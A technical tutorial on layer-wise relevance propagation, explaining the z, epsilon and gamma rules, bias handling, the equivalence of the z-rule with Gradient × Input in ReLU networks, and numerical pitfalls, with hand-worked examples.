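# Layer-wise relevance propagation: choosing between the z, epsilon and gamma rules for classification and regression

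## What layer-wise relevance propagation computes

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It starts with the number the network outputs for one input and passes that number back through the network, layer by layer, until each input feature, such as a pixel or a temperature reading, has a signed share of it, called its relevance. Roughly, a feature with positive relevance raised the output, and one with negative relevance lowered it.

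Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They tried it on handwritten digits, on a pretrained network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and on an older type of classifier that is not a neural network. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a page by one of the groups behind the method, lists later versions for recurrent networks and for clustering. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies the method to language models that also take images, scoring the relevance of individual tokens, the small pieces of input the model processes.

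### One neuron with numbers

A feed-forward network consists of neurons in layers, and each neuron does a small calculation on the values from the layer before. Take a neuron with three inputs whose values are 2, 1 and 3. These values are activations, written a_j for neuron j; in the input layer they are simply the features. Each connection has a weight, w_jk, which training sets and which stays fixed afterwards. Let the weights here be 1.5, −2 and 0.5. Activation times weight gives the contribution of each input, so the contributions are 3, −2 and 1.5. The neuron adds them up and then adds its bias, a constant of its own, here −0.5. The result, 2, is the pre-activation:

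z_k = Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k

An activation function is then applied to the pre-activation. The most common one, ReLU (rectified linear unit), keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so this neuron passes on 2. If the second input were 3 instead of 1, the contributions would be 3, −6 and 1.5, the pre-activation would be −2, and the neuron would pass on 0. Without this nonlinear step, a stack of layers would collapse into one weighted sum, leaving little to explain. The output neuron usually has no ReLU, so a network's output can have either sign.

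### Attribution and sensitivity

For a model's output f(x) on an input x with features x_1 to x_d, LRP assigns the features relevances R_1 to R_d that add up, at least approximately, to f(x). This is a form of attribution, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines as decomposing a single prediction into contributions from its features. In a linear model, the decomposition can be read directly from the formula. For example, an invented model prices a flat, in thousands of euros, at 3 times its floor area in square metres, minus 20 times its distance from the city centre in kilometres, plus 50. It prices a flat of 60 square metres, 4 kilometres from the centre, at 180 − 80 + 50 = 150. It prices a flat of the same size half a kilometre from the centre at 180 − 10 + 50 = 220.

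| Flat and feature | Value | Sensitivity | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flat, floor area | 60 m² | +3 per m² | +180 |
| First flat, distance | 4 km | −20 per km | −80 |
| Second flat, floor area | 60 m² | +3 per m² | +180 |
| Second flat, distance | 0.5 km | −20 per km | −10 |

People also often use "importance" to mean sensitivity. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, define sensitivity as the change in the output for a unit change in one feature, and estimate it with the partial derivative. In a linear model the derivative is the weight, so both flats have the same sensitivities. The attribution of distance shrinks from −80 to −10 because the second flat's distance is much smaller. Attributions are in thousands of euros, like the price, while sensitivities are in thousands of euros per kilometre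 or per square metre. Measuring distance in metres would therefore change its sensitivity to −0.02 but leave the first flat's attribution at −80.

In a deep network, sensitivity and LRP relevance can point to quite different features. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares them on a photograph of a scooter. The empty street in the background has high sensitivity because painting something like a motorbike there would raise the scooter score, while LRP puts the relevance on the scooter itself. *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives the algebraic reason. A common sensitivity score is the squared derivative, and these scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, so they break down the function's local slope, not its value.

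Sensitivity and attribution differ just as much in regression. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose states trace two lobes and in which tiny differences grow quickly. Sensitivity is highest between the lobes, where a slight push decides which lobe comes next. Gradient × Input, an attribution method that multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it, gives two of the three inputs hardly any credit in that region because both are near zero. Over 500 sampled states, the correlation between the signed sensitivities and the signed attributions from Gradient × Input and LRP lay between −0.08 and 0.02, so neither sensitivity nor attribution can stand in for the other. A forecaster can use sensitivity to find where a better measurement would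 help most, and LRP to see what the forecast consists of.

### Joint effects and the Shapley value

The choice of attribution method hardly matters for a linear model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that Gradient × Input and LRP with the epsilon rule both return weight times feature value for such a model. The methods start to disagree when the model is non-linear. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues, 2021) gives a very simple example, f(x, y) = x · y, where the two features matter only jointly. With x = 3 and y = 4, the output is 12, but Gradient × Input attributes 12 to each feature, so the attributions sum to twice the output.

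Game theory has an answer to this kind of problem, which it first met as the question of how cooperating players should divide their winnings. The Shapley value of a feature is its average effect on the output over all orders in which one can add the features. If x comes first in the example, it adds nothing, because y is still zero, and y then adds 12. If y comes first, the roles swap. Each feature gets 6. In general,

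R_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in it, and f(S) is the output with only those features present. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, recall the classic result that no other division satisfies four fairly modest conditions at once: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature with no effect gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two functions are the sums of their shares.

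This makes the Shapley value a natural standard for judging faster methods. A standard is needed because attribution methods can disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But the Shapley value depends on what it means for a feature to be absent. In the flat model, setting an absent distance to zero moves the flat to the city centre, and setting an absent floor area to zero describes a flat that cannot exist. Other options are to fill in average values or to average over the values that usually go with the features still present. Sarpong and Commey point out that filling in values independently and conditioning on the present features agree only if the features are statistically independent, which they seldom are in real data. Whether a method agrees with the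 Shapley value can therefore depend on how absence is defined.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Twenty features have about a million subsets. Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit for exact computation at 15 or 20 features for most problems, far fewer than the tens of thousands of pixels in a small photograph.

### Class scores and continuous outputs

For a classifier, the number to explain is usually the logit, the score for one class before the softmax function turns the scores of all classes into probabilities. People often read the logit as the amount of evidence for the class. In the two-class setting of Bach and colleagues, a positive output means that the object is present, a negative output means that it is absent, and zero is the decision boundary, where uncertainty is greatest. Relevance can then be read as evidence for or against the object's presence.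 In a classifier that separates urban scenes from everything else, buildings and cars should get positive relevance and trees negative. This reading is somewhat less exact with many classes, because the class with the highest logit wins even if that logit is negative. A user can also start from the logit of a class that lost to see which features supported it.

A regression network outputs a quantity, such as a price, an age or tomorrow's temperature. Letzgus and colleagues note that, unlike classification, regression has no class whose meaning supplies the context, no decision boundary, and no output that doubles as a rough measure of confidence. But a regression output has a unit, and a suitable explanation can have the same unit. If the network predicts prices in thousands of euros, for example, a relevance of −80 means 80,000 euros off the price. The sizes of the relevances then matter,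 whereas they may not to someone who only wants to see whether a heatmap, a picture of the relevances, covers the cat in an image.

The signs of relevance scores also need careful interpretation in regression. Suppose a network predicts a temperature 2 degrees below the seasonal average, with a relevance of −3 for cloud cover and +1 for wind direction. Here the negative relevance supports the prediction and the positive relevance opposes it. Both signs are equally interesting, because a negative output doesn't mean that something is absent. A rule that treats positive and negative contributions unequally may suit someone looking for evidence of a cat but distort the balance of effects behind a temperature. The user also has to choose a reference value, the output against which the prediction is explained, because zero is no longer the obvious choice. Few people, for example, wonder why a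 flat costs 150,000 euros rather than nothing.

### Two passes and three rules

LRP needs one forward and one backward pass. In the forward pass, the network computes its prediction as usual and the software stores the activations. The backward pass starts by setting the output neuron's relevance to the output value, which is the logit for a classifier. Each neuron then passes its relevance back to the neurons that fed it, in shares that depend on what each contributed. A neuron that fed several others adds up the relevance it receives from them. Samek, Arras and colleagues report that a graphics processor can produce hundreds of these explanations per second.

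LRP is defined by constraints that leave open exactly how a neuron should divide its relevance. The main one is conservation, meaning that relevance has the same total in every layer. Bach and colleagues, who defined LRP this way, noted that different algorithms can satisfy the constraints and give different results. Their counterexample also applies to the first flat. If we divide its price of 150 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two contributions, floor area gets about 104 and distance about 46. The total is right, but distance now seems to have raised the price. If we instead add half the bias to each contribution, the shares are 205 and −55, which also total 150 and have sensible signs. Both explanations satisfy conservation, so the choice of rule has to rest on something else.

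The z-rule, or LRP-0, shares a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, whether positive or negative. The epsilon rule adds a small term to the denominator, which keeps relevance from becoming very large at neurons whose contributions nearly cancel. The gamma rule increases the positive weights before sharing, so positive contributions count for more, but negative ones still count.

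A user can also apply different rules in different layers, and Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) treat the choice at each layer as a separate topic in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Samek, Montavon and colleagues concluded in 2016 that no single rule serves all models and datasets equally well. Theorists are still working out what choosing a rule means. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) recasts it as choosing a reference pattern of flow through the network, with conservation as a constraint on the result. To explain a prediction, a user has to decide which rule suits each layer and kind of output. Most of the experience behind the usual answers comes from image classifiers, and Letzgus and colleagues discourage carrying methods from classification over to regression unchanged.

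## Running the backward pass with the z-rule

The z-rule, which shares relevance in proportion to contributions, was the first rule that Bach and colleagues proposed for neural networks, and most later rules are modifications of it, which is why Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, call it the simple rule. Suppose neuron k has relevance R_k. Neuron j in the layer below contributed a_j w_jk to the pre-activation z_k, so it receives the fraction a_j w_jk / z_k of R_k. Summing over all the neurons that j feeds gives its relevance:

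R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / z_k) R_k

Each term in the sum is a message from neuron k to neuron j. The denominator z_k is the full pre-activation, including the bias. Some published formulas leave the bias out, which can change the results greatly.

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Run the forward pass and store the activations and pre-activations of every layer.
2. Choose the output neuron to explain and set its relevance to its output value. Set the relevance of all other output neurons to zero.
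3. For every connection into the top layer, compute the message (a_j w_jk / z_k) R_k.
4. Add up the messages that arrive at each neuron of the layer below. The total is that neuron's relevance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 one layer further down until the relevance reaches the input features.

The backward pass has no separate step for the activation function. Bach and colleagues point out that once R_k is known, the way it divides among the inputs doesn't depend on the activation function. The function matters only earlier, because it determines a_k, which determines how much relevance neuron k received from the layer above.

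Image classifiers also contain pooling and normalisation layers, and Samek and colleagues describe the usual way to handle them. A max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest of a group of values, sends all its relevance to the neuron that had that value. An average-pooling layer is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the z-rule applies unchanged. Users merge batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers, into the weights of a neighbouring layer before the backward pass starts.

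### A network worked by hand

This example uses a network with two inputs, x_1 = 2 and x_2 = 1, two hidden ReLU neurons, one output neuron and no biases. The first hidden neuron has weights 1 and −1, so its contributions are 2 and −1 and its pre-activation is 1. The second has weights 0.5 and 1, so its contributions are 1 and 1 and its pre-activation is 2. Both pre-activations are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output weights are 3 and −1, so the hidden neurons contribute 3 and −2, and the output is 1.

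The backward pass starts with a relevance of 1 at the output. The first hidden neuron receives (3/1) · 1 = 3 and the second receives (−2/1) · 1 = −2. Each then divides its relevance between the two inputs:

| Hidden neuron | Contributions of x_1 and x_2 | Pre-activation | Relevance | Message to x_1 | Message to x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 and −1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Second | 1 and 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
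| Sum of messages | | | | 5 | −4 |

The relevances of the inputs are 5 and −4, which add up to the output of 1.

Bach and colleagues note that a message has the opposite sign to R_k whenever the contribution opposes the neuron's total. The second input lowers the first hidden neuron's total, and that neuron raises the output, so the message is −3. Both inputs raise the second hidden neuron's total, and that neuron lowers the output, so both messages are −1. The output of 1 has split into two relevances that are each at least four times as large in magnitude. This is consistent with conservation, which fixes only the sum of the relevances.

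### Conservation and the bias

The proof of conservation takes two lines when there are no biases. The fractions that neuron k hands out are a_j w_jk / z_k, and without a bias z_k is just the sum of the numerators, so the fractions add up to 1:

Σ_j a_j w_jk / z_k = z_k / z_k = 1

Adding up the relevances of the lower layer and swapping the order of the two sums then gives

Σ_j R_j = Σ_k R_k Σ_j (a_j w_jk / z_k) = Σ_k R_k

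Every layer therefore has the same total relevance as the one above it, and the top layer's total is the network's output. This only requires z_k to be nonzero.

With a bias, the contributions add up to z_k − b_k instead of z_k. The layer below receives the fraction (z_k − b_k) / z_k of R_k, and the bias receives b_k / z_k. The first fraction can be larger than 1. For example, the single neuron from the introduction had a bias of −0.5 and a pre-activation of 2, so its inputs receive 2.5/2, or 125%, of its relevance, and the bias receives −25%. Bach and colleagues therefore write that the bias absorbs or injects relevance. Samek and colleagues treat the bias as one more recipient, so the total including the bias is still exact. The relevances of the features alone add up only approximately to the output, and the approximation may be poor in a network with large biases.

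Adding a bias of 1 to the first hidden neuron in the example raises its pre-activation from 1 to 2 and the output from 1 to 4. The hidden relevances become 6 and −2. The first hidden neuron sends (2/2) · 6 = 6 to x_1 and (−1/2) · 6 = −3 to x_2, exactly as before, and the remaining 3 goes to its bias. The input relevances are still 5 and −4, so they add up to 1 even though the output is now 4.

There are two ways to make the features account for the whole output. One, which Bach and colleagues mention, is to spread the bias's share over the neuron's inputs, for example in equal parts. The other is to leave the bias out of the denominator, so that the fractions add up to 1 again.

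| Treatment of the bias | Relevance of x_1 | Relevance of x_2 | Relevance of the bias | Sum over features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it in the denominator | 5 | −4 | 3 | 1 |
| Split its share equally between the inputs | 6.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Leave it out of the denominator | 11 | −7 | 0 | 4 |

The last two rows have the right sum, but neither is an improvement. Splitting the bias equally credits the inputs with something that doesn't depend on them, so even a feature whose value or weight is zero would get a share. Leaving the bias out of the denominator inflates both relevances here, and the distortion can be much larger in other cases. The most transparent option is to keep the bias in the denominator and report its share separately.

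A related method, DeepLIFT, avoids the problem by explaining the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a chosen reference input. Koenen and Wright explain that the biases cancel because they are the same in both. In regression, the output neuron's bias needs separate consideration because it shifts every prediction by the same amount.

### Why the z-rule equals Gradient × Input

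In ReLU networks, the z-rule gives the same result as Gradient × Input. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) and *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) both showed this less than a year and a half after Bach and colleagues presented LRP. Bach and colleagues had described LRP as different in kind from methods that use derivatives, and noted that it doesn't require differentiable activation functions.

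The proof works down from the output, one layer at a time. The claim is that every neuron's relevance is its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation:

R_k = a_k · ∂f/∂a_k

This holds at the output neuron, where the relevance is f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1. Suppose it also holds for all neurons k in some layer. Inserting it into the z-rule gives the relevance of a neuron j one layer down:

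R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / z_k) · a_k · ∂f/∂a_k

If neuron k is active, ReLU has left its pre-activation unchanged, so a_k = z_k and the two cancel. If it is inactive, a_k is zero and the term vanishes. What remains is

R_j = a_j · Σ_(active k) w_jk · ∂f/∂a_k

By the chain rule, the sum is the derivative of the output with respect to a_j, because an active ReLU neuron has slope 1 and an inactive one has slope 0. The claim therefore also holds for neuron j's layer and, by the same argument, for every layer down to the features, where R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

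In the example without biases, a unit increase in x_1 raises the first hidden neuron by 1 and the second by 0.5. The derivative of the output with respect to x_1 is therefore 3 · 1 − 1 · 0.5 = 2.5, and multiplying it by x_1 = 2 gives 5. The derivative with respect to x_2 is 3 · (−1) − 1 · 1 = −4, and multiplying it by x_2 = 1 gives −4. The products 5 and −4 are the relevances from the backward pass.

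Kindermans and colleagues handle biases by treating each one as the weight of an additional neuron whose activation is always 1. The same proof then covers that neuron, and its relevance is the bias times the derivative of the output with respect to the pre-activation. A ReLU network's output therefore splits exactly into two sums:

f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_k b_k · ∂f/∂z_k

With the bias of 1 on the first hidden neuron, this is 5 − 4 + 1 · 3 = 4. It also explains why the bias didn't change the input relevances. Both hidden neurons were active with and without the bias, so the derivatives stayed the same. Kindermans and colleagues include max-pooling in their proof, and they take the result as support for the z-rule. For any one input, a ReLU network performs the same calculation as some linear function, and the z-rule correctly breaks down that function.

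*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* gives a more general version. For any activation function g, the z-rule is Gradient × Input with each neuron's slope g′(z) replaced by the ratio g(z)/z. For ReLU, both are 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't. The slope and ratio are also equal for variants of ReLU that multiply negative inputs by a small constant. Shrikumar and colleagues state the result for all piecewise-linear activation functions, which is slightly too broad, because each piece must also lie on a line through the origin. For example, a ReLU capped at 6 outputs 6 at a pre-activation of 12, so the ratio is 0.5 but the slope is 0.

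Later papers report the same equivalence, with small differences in wording. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) breaks a network's output into interaction effects between features and compares how each method allocates them. It finds that, with ReLU, Gradient × Input and LRP with the epsilon rule allocate these effects in the same way and give the same attributions in an experiment. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes the equivalence as holding up to a scaling factor. Such a factor arises when the backward pass starts from a value other than the output. If the logit is 8 and the software starts from 1, every relevance is an eighth of the Gradient × Input value.

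Because of this equivalence, someone who wants the z-rule throughout a ReLU network doesn't need LRP software. Any deep learning library can compute the gradient, and multiplying it by the input involves no division. Tests of Gradient × Input on ReLU networks are also tests of the z-rule. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* relies on this in its experiments, which compare DeepLIFT with Gradient × Input instead of LRP because its authors knew of no LRP implementation that ran easily on graphics processors.

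The z-rule also has the gradient's limitations. Gradient × Input estimates how far the output would fall if a feature were set to zero, assuming the network stays linear along the way. In the example without biases, the estimate is right for x_2, because setting x_2 to zero raises the output from 1 to 5, which matches its relevance of −4. But setting x_1 to zero lowers the output by only 2, from 1 to −1, although its relevance is 5. As x_1 moves to zero, the first hidden neuron's pre-activation drops below zero and ReLU cuts it off, which a derivative at the original input can't account for.

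Shrikumar and colleagues give a starker case. In their small network, the output is 0.5 when both inputs are zero and 0.1 when both are −1. The inputs of −1 lower the output by switching off a hidden neuron. With that neuron off, both derivatives are zero, so the z-rule assigns the inputs no relevance. The same may happen in trained networks. Shrikumar and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect DNA sequences that contain two particular patterns. In the sequence they show, Gradient × Input missed one of the patterns and DeepLIFT found both. This is a single example chosen by DeepLIFT's developers, so it shows that the failure can occur but not how often.

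### Noisy gradients, not exploding fractions

The usual objection to the z-rule, raised by Bach and colleagues, is that messages can become arbitrarily large when the denominator, z_k, is small. Koenen and Wright add that large positive and negative contributions may cancel in z_k, and that the resulting magnification can build up in a deep network until the numbers reach the limits of what a computer can represent. Higgs and colleagues introduce the epsilon rule to stop near-zero pre-activations from inflating relevance.

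For a ReLU network with the z-rule in every layer, this account is wrong. Higgs and colleagues note, just after giving it, that the z-rule reduces to something like Gradient × Input in such networks, and a gradient has no small denominators in it. The proof shows what happens to them. Dividing both sides of R_k = a_k · ∂f/∂a_k by the pre-activation gives, for an active neuron,

R_k / z_k = ∂f/∂a_k

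A neuron with a tiny pre-activation also has a tiny activation, so it contributes very little to the layer above and receives very little relevance. When the z-rule divides this relevance by the pre-activation, the two small factors cancel, leaving the derivative of the output with respect to the neuron's activation. This derivative can't exceed the sum, over all paths from the neuron to the output, of the products of the absolute weights along each path, which is finite in a trained network.

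Suppose a hidden neuron without a bias has contributions of 1 and −0.99 and connects to the output with a weight of 3. Its pre-activation is 0.01 and its relevance is 0.03, so it sends messages of 3 and −2.97. If the contributions are 1 and −0.9999, the denominator and the relevance are both a hundred times smaller, and the messages are 3 and −2.9997. Bach and colleagues' statement is true for a neuron whose relevance stays fixed while its pre-activation shrinks, but the z-rule itself never produces this in a ReLU network.

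Koenen and Wright's concern about depth still holds in a weaker form. Large weights can make gradients grow from layer to layer, and relevance then grows with them. A neuron whose contributions nearly cancel plays no special part in this growth.

The z-rule produces poor explanations in deep networks. Samek and colleagues attribute this to shattered gradients, the tendency of a deep network's gradient to look increasingly like random noise. A small change to the input switches some neurons on and others off, and each switch changes the derivative abruptly. Neighbouring pixels may then get large relevances of opposite sign for no visible reason.

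*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* tested how well relevances predict what the network does by setting randomly chosen groups of features to zero and checking whether the change in the output correlated with the sum of their relevances. It used a hundred groups of each size and averaged over about a thousand inputs per dataset. On Inception V3, a deep network for classifying photographs, all the gradient-based methods, including the z-rule's equivalent, predicted the signs poorly, and their heatmaps were finely speckled. The correlations were much better on simpler models, so depth and complexity seem to matter a good deal.

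The z-rule multiplies by the input, so the input is a second source of noise in the heatmaps. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU neurons on handwritten digits, then added random noise to the images, with a standard deviation of up to 0.8 for pixels scaled from 0 to 1. With clean images, the z-rule's heatmaps were very crisp. This was partly an artefact, because the background pixels were zero and so had zero relevance whatever their derivative. As the noise increased, the heatmaps got worse, while maps of the gradient alone stayed fairly stable.

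Kindermans and colleagues explain this through the rule's root point, an input at which the neuron's value is zero. The z-rule corresponds to a root point with all inputs at zero, which amounts to treating the whole input as signal. They also cite earlier work in which noise decreased towards the higher layers of a network, and conclude that the z-rule is reliable in those layers but needs care near the input. Their experiment was small, and they judged the heatmaps by eye. Samek and colleagues reach much the same view from experience with deeper networks and would reserve the z-rule for simple functions such as the very top layers.

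### When small denominators do harm

The most common problem occurs when a neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero. Its relevance is then also zero, and the formula produces 0/0. This happens, for instance, when a neuron has no bias and its inputs are all black pixels. Software that divides by the activation instead of the pre-activation produces 0/0 at every inactive neuron. The result is "not a number", which then spreads to every feature below. The correct message is zero, which one line of code can set. The epsilon rule also prevents the error.

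Real blow-ups occur when a neuron's pre-activation is small but its relevance isn't. This can happen when the activation function doesn't pass through zero. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, outputs about 0.5 when its pre-activation is near 0. The ratio of output to pre-activation, g(z)/z, is therefore about 50 at a pre-activation of 0.01 and about 5,000 at 0.0001, although the slope is only 0.25. The softplus function, a smooth version of ReLU, has the same problem because it outputs about 0.69 at zero.

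*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* compared digit classifiers with four activation functions. With sigmoid and softplus, LRP concentrated relevance on a few pixels and gave no meaningful explanation, even with a small stabilising term in the denominator. The paper suggests the unbounded ratio of the activation function's output to its input only as a probable cause, but the arithmetic makes this explanation convincing. Tanh is also S-shaped, but it passes through the origin and does not cause this problem. Its ratio never exceeds 1, but the ratio differs from the slope, so the z-rule no longer equals Gradient × Input. Bach and colleagues had justified the z-rule only for tanh and ReLU, and gave passing through the origin as a condition.

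The same problem can arise at the output of a network whose hidden neurons are all ReLU. If a classifier ends in a sigmoid and the user starts from the probability, a prediction near 0.5 has a relevance near 0.5 but a pre-activation near zero. Shrikumar and colleagues avoid this by starting from the value before the sigmoid.

A second cause is mixing rules. Under the epsilon and gamma rules, a neuron's relevance still contains its activation as a factor, as Samek and colleagues' derivation shows, so the denominator in a z-rule layer below cancels as before. But other rules can give a lot of relevance to a neuron with almost no activation. For example, Bach and colleagues' alpha-beta rule divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions. In one common setting, the positive contributions share twice the original relevance and the negative ones share its negative.

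Suppose an output of 4.99 is the sum of two contributions, 5 and −0.01, and the second comes from a hidden neuron with an activation of 0.01. The z-rule would give this neuron a relevance of −0.01, but the alpha-beta rule gives it −4.99 because it is the only negative contributor. If the neuron's own inputs contributed 1 and −0.99, and the z-rule is used for this next step, they receive relevances of −499 and 494.01. With the z-rule in both layers, they would have received −1 and 0.99. Bach and colleagues introduced the alpha-beta rule to stabilise the calculation, but a rule that is stable when used throughout a network can still produce very large relevances when combined with another rule.

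The third cause is a denominator without its bias. Take an active ReLU neuron with contributions of 1 and −0.99 and a bias of 0.5. Its pre-activation is 0.51, and suppose its relevance is also 0.51. With the bias in the denominator, the inputs receive 1 and −0.99, and the bias receives 0.5. Without it, the denominator is 0.01:

- first input: (1 / 0.01) · 0.51 = 51
- second input: (−0.99 / 0.01) · 0.51 = −50.49

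These messages sum to 0.51, so conservation holds exactly, but each is 51 times too large. The cancellation that protects the z-rule fails here because the denominator is not equal to the ReLU output.

Omitting the bias from the denominator can also flip the signs of the messages. With contributions of 0.4 and −0.5 and the same bias of 0.5, the pre-activation is 0.4, but the contributions sum to −0.1. If the relevance is 0.4, the correct messages are 0.4 and −0.5. Without the bias they become −1.6 and 2, so the input that raised the neuron's value appears to have lowered it.

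This mistake is easy to make because some published formulas omit the bias. Bach and colleagues use one in their introductory example, although their rule for neural networks includes the bias. Shrikumar and colleagues began from a published summary of LRP whose denominator had no bias, and had to add it to make their proof work. They remark that conservation requires the bias, which is true only if the bias counts as a recipient of relevance. A user who checks software by adding up the features' relevances will therefore wrongly favour the version without the bias, because its sum matches the output.

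Comparing the result with Gradient × Input is a better test. In a ReLU network with the z-rule in every layer, the two should agree for every feature, apart from rounding. Koenen and Wright accepted differences of up to one millionth when they compared their package with others, and a missing bias usually produces a much larger difference.

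## Stabilising the denominator with the epsilon rule

The epsilon rule is the z-rule with a positive constant, epsilon (ε), added to the magnitude of every denominator. Bach and colleagues proposed it directly after the z-rule, as a remedy for small denominators. Koenen and Wright write it as

R_j = Σ_k [ a_j w_jk / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)) ] · R_k

Epsilon takes the sign of the pre-activation, so adding it moves the denominator away from zero. With an epsilon of 0.1, a pre-activation of 2 gives a denominator of 2.1, and −2 gives −2.1. When epsilon is 0, the rule is the same as the z-rule.

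The epsilon rule needs a convention for the sign of a pre-activation that is exactly zero. The sign function in most numerical software returns 0 in this case. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, defines the sign the same way, which leaves the denominator at zero. Anders's *core.py* (2021), part of the source code of Zennit, an LRP library for PyTorch, defines it as +1 instead, so the denominator becomes epsilon. tdhook, a library with code adapted from Zennit, does the same.

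### What each neuron passes on

Compared with the z-rule, the epsilon rule multiplies every message from neuron k by

z_k / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)) = |z_k| / (|z_k| + ε)

The two sides are equal because z_k is its magnitude times its sign, and the sign cancels. For a neuron without a bias, |z_k| / (|z_k| + ε) is also the fraction of its relevance that it passes on. The rest, ε / (|z_k| + ε), is lost. With an epsilon of 0.1, such a neuron passes on 99% of its relevance at a pre-activation of 10, 91% at 1, 50% at 0.1, and 9% at 0.01.

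If the neuron has a bias, its relevance splits three ways. The inputs receive the fraction (z_k − b_k) / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)), the bias receives b_k / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)), and epsilon absorbs ε / (|z_k| + ε). These fractions add up to 1.

The epsilon rule shrinks all the messages from one neuron by the same factor, so they keep their signs and proportions. Contributions of 3 and −2 still receive relevance in the ratio 3 to −2. Because of this shrinkage, the rule can't guarantee conservation. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) also note this lack of a guarantee in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

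However, the epsilon rule can change the sign of a feature's relevance, even though it preserves the sign of each message. This is because a feature usually receives messages from many neurons, and each neuron scales its messages by its own factor. Suppose that under the z-rule a feature receives 1 from a neuron with a pre-activation of 0.1 and −0.8 from a neuron with a pre-activation of 2, so its relevance is 0.2. With an epsilon of 0.1, the messages become 0.5 and about −0.76, and the relevance becomes −0.26.

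### The two-input network again

In the network from the previous section, without biases, the output is 1 and the hidden pre-activations are 1 and 2. Let epsilon be 0.1 in both layers. The output neuron's contributions of 3 and −2 now have a denominator of 1.1, so the hidden neurons receive 2.73 and −1.82. The first hidden neuron also has a denominator of 1.1, and the second has 2.1:

| Hidden neuron | Relevance | Message to x_1 | Message to x_2 | Absorbed by epsilon |
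|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.73 | 4.96 | −2.48 | 0.25 |
| Second | −1.82 | −0.87 | −0.87 | −0.09 |
| Sum | 0.91 | 4.09 | −3.35 | 0.16 |

The input relevances are about 4.09 and −3.35, compared with 5 and −4 under the z-rule. They add up to 0.75, so a quarter of the output is missing. Relevance of 0.09 was lost at the output neuron and 0.16 at the hidden layer.

The second hidden neuron's loss is negative because its relevance is negative, so it partly cancels the first neuron's loss. Adding up the absolute losses gives 0.43 instead of 0.25. In other networks, the feature relevances can add up to more than the output. Suppose the hidden pre-activations were 3 and 0.2 and the output weights 1 and −10. The contributions to the output would again be 3 and −2. With an epsilon of 0.1 in the hidden layer only, the two neurons would pass on 2.90 and −1.33, which add up to 1.57. The sum of the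 relevances is therefore a poor measure of how much relevance epsilon has removed.

### A safeguard or a filter

Epsilon has two uses that need very different values. A millionth is enough to avoid dividing by zero. Removing noise from the explanation by suppressing neurons whose contributions nearly cancel takes a value that is not negligible next to typical pre-activations. Zennit's documentation describes epsilon as "not always only a stabilizer value". Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* therefore keeps the name "epsilon" for the epsilon rule and calls the equivalent setting in other rules "stabilizer".

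When epsilon is tiny, the epsilon rule gives almost the same result as the z-rule. If pre-activations are around 1 and epsilon is a millionth, each neuron loses about a millionth of its relevance. In a ReLU network, the attributions then match Gradient × Input to several decimal places, including its noise. A study that reports using the epsilon rule with such a default has in effect tested the z-rule.

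A tiny epsilon also barely reduces the very large relevances described in the previous section. In the example where mixing the alpha-beta rule and the z-rule gave an input a relevance of −499, an epsilon of a millionth changes it only to −498.95, while an epsilon of 0.1 changes it to about −45. In a sigmoid network, the ratio of a neuron's output to its denominator can still reach 0.5 / ε, which is 500,000 for an epsilon of a millionth.

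The filtering effect is easiest to see in a ReLU network. The proof that the z-rule equals Gradient × Input relied on a_k / z_k being 1 for every active neuron. Under the epsilon rule this ratio becomes

a_k / (z_k + ε) = z_k / (z_k + ε)

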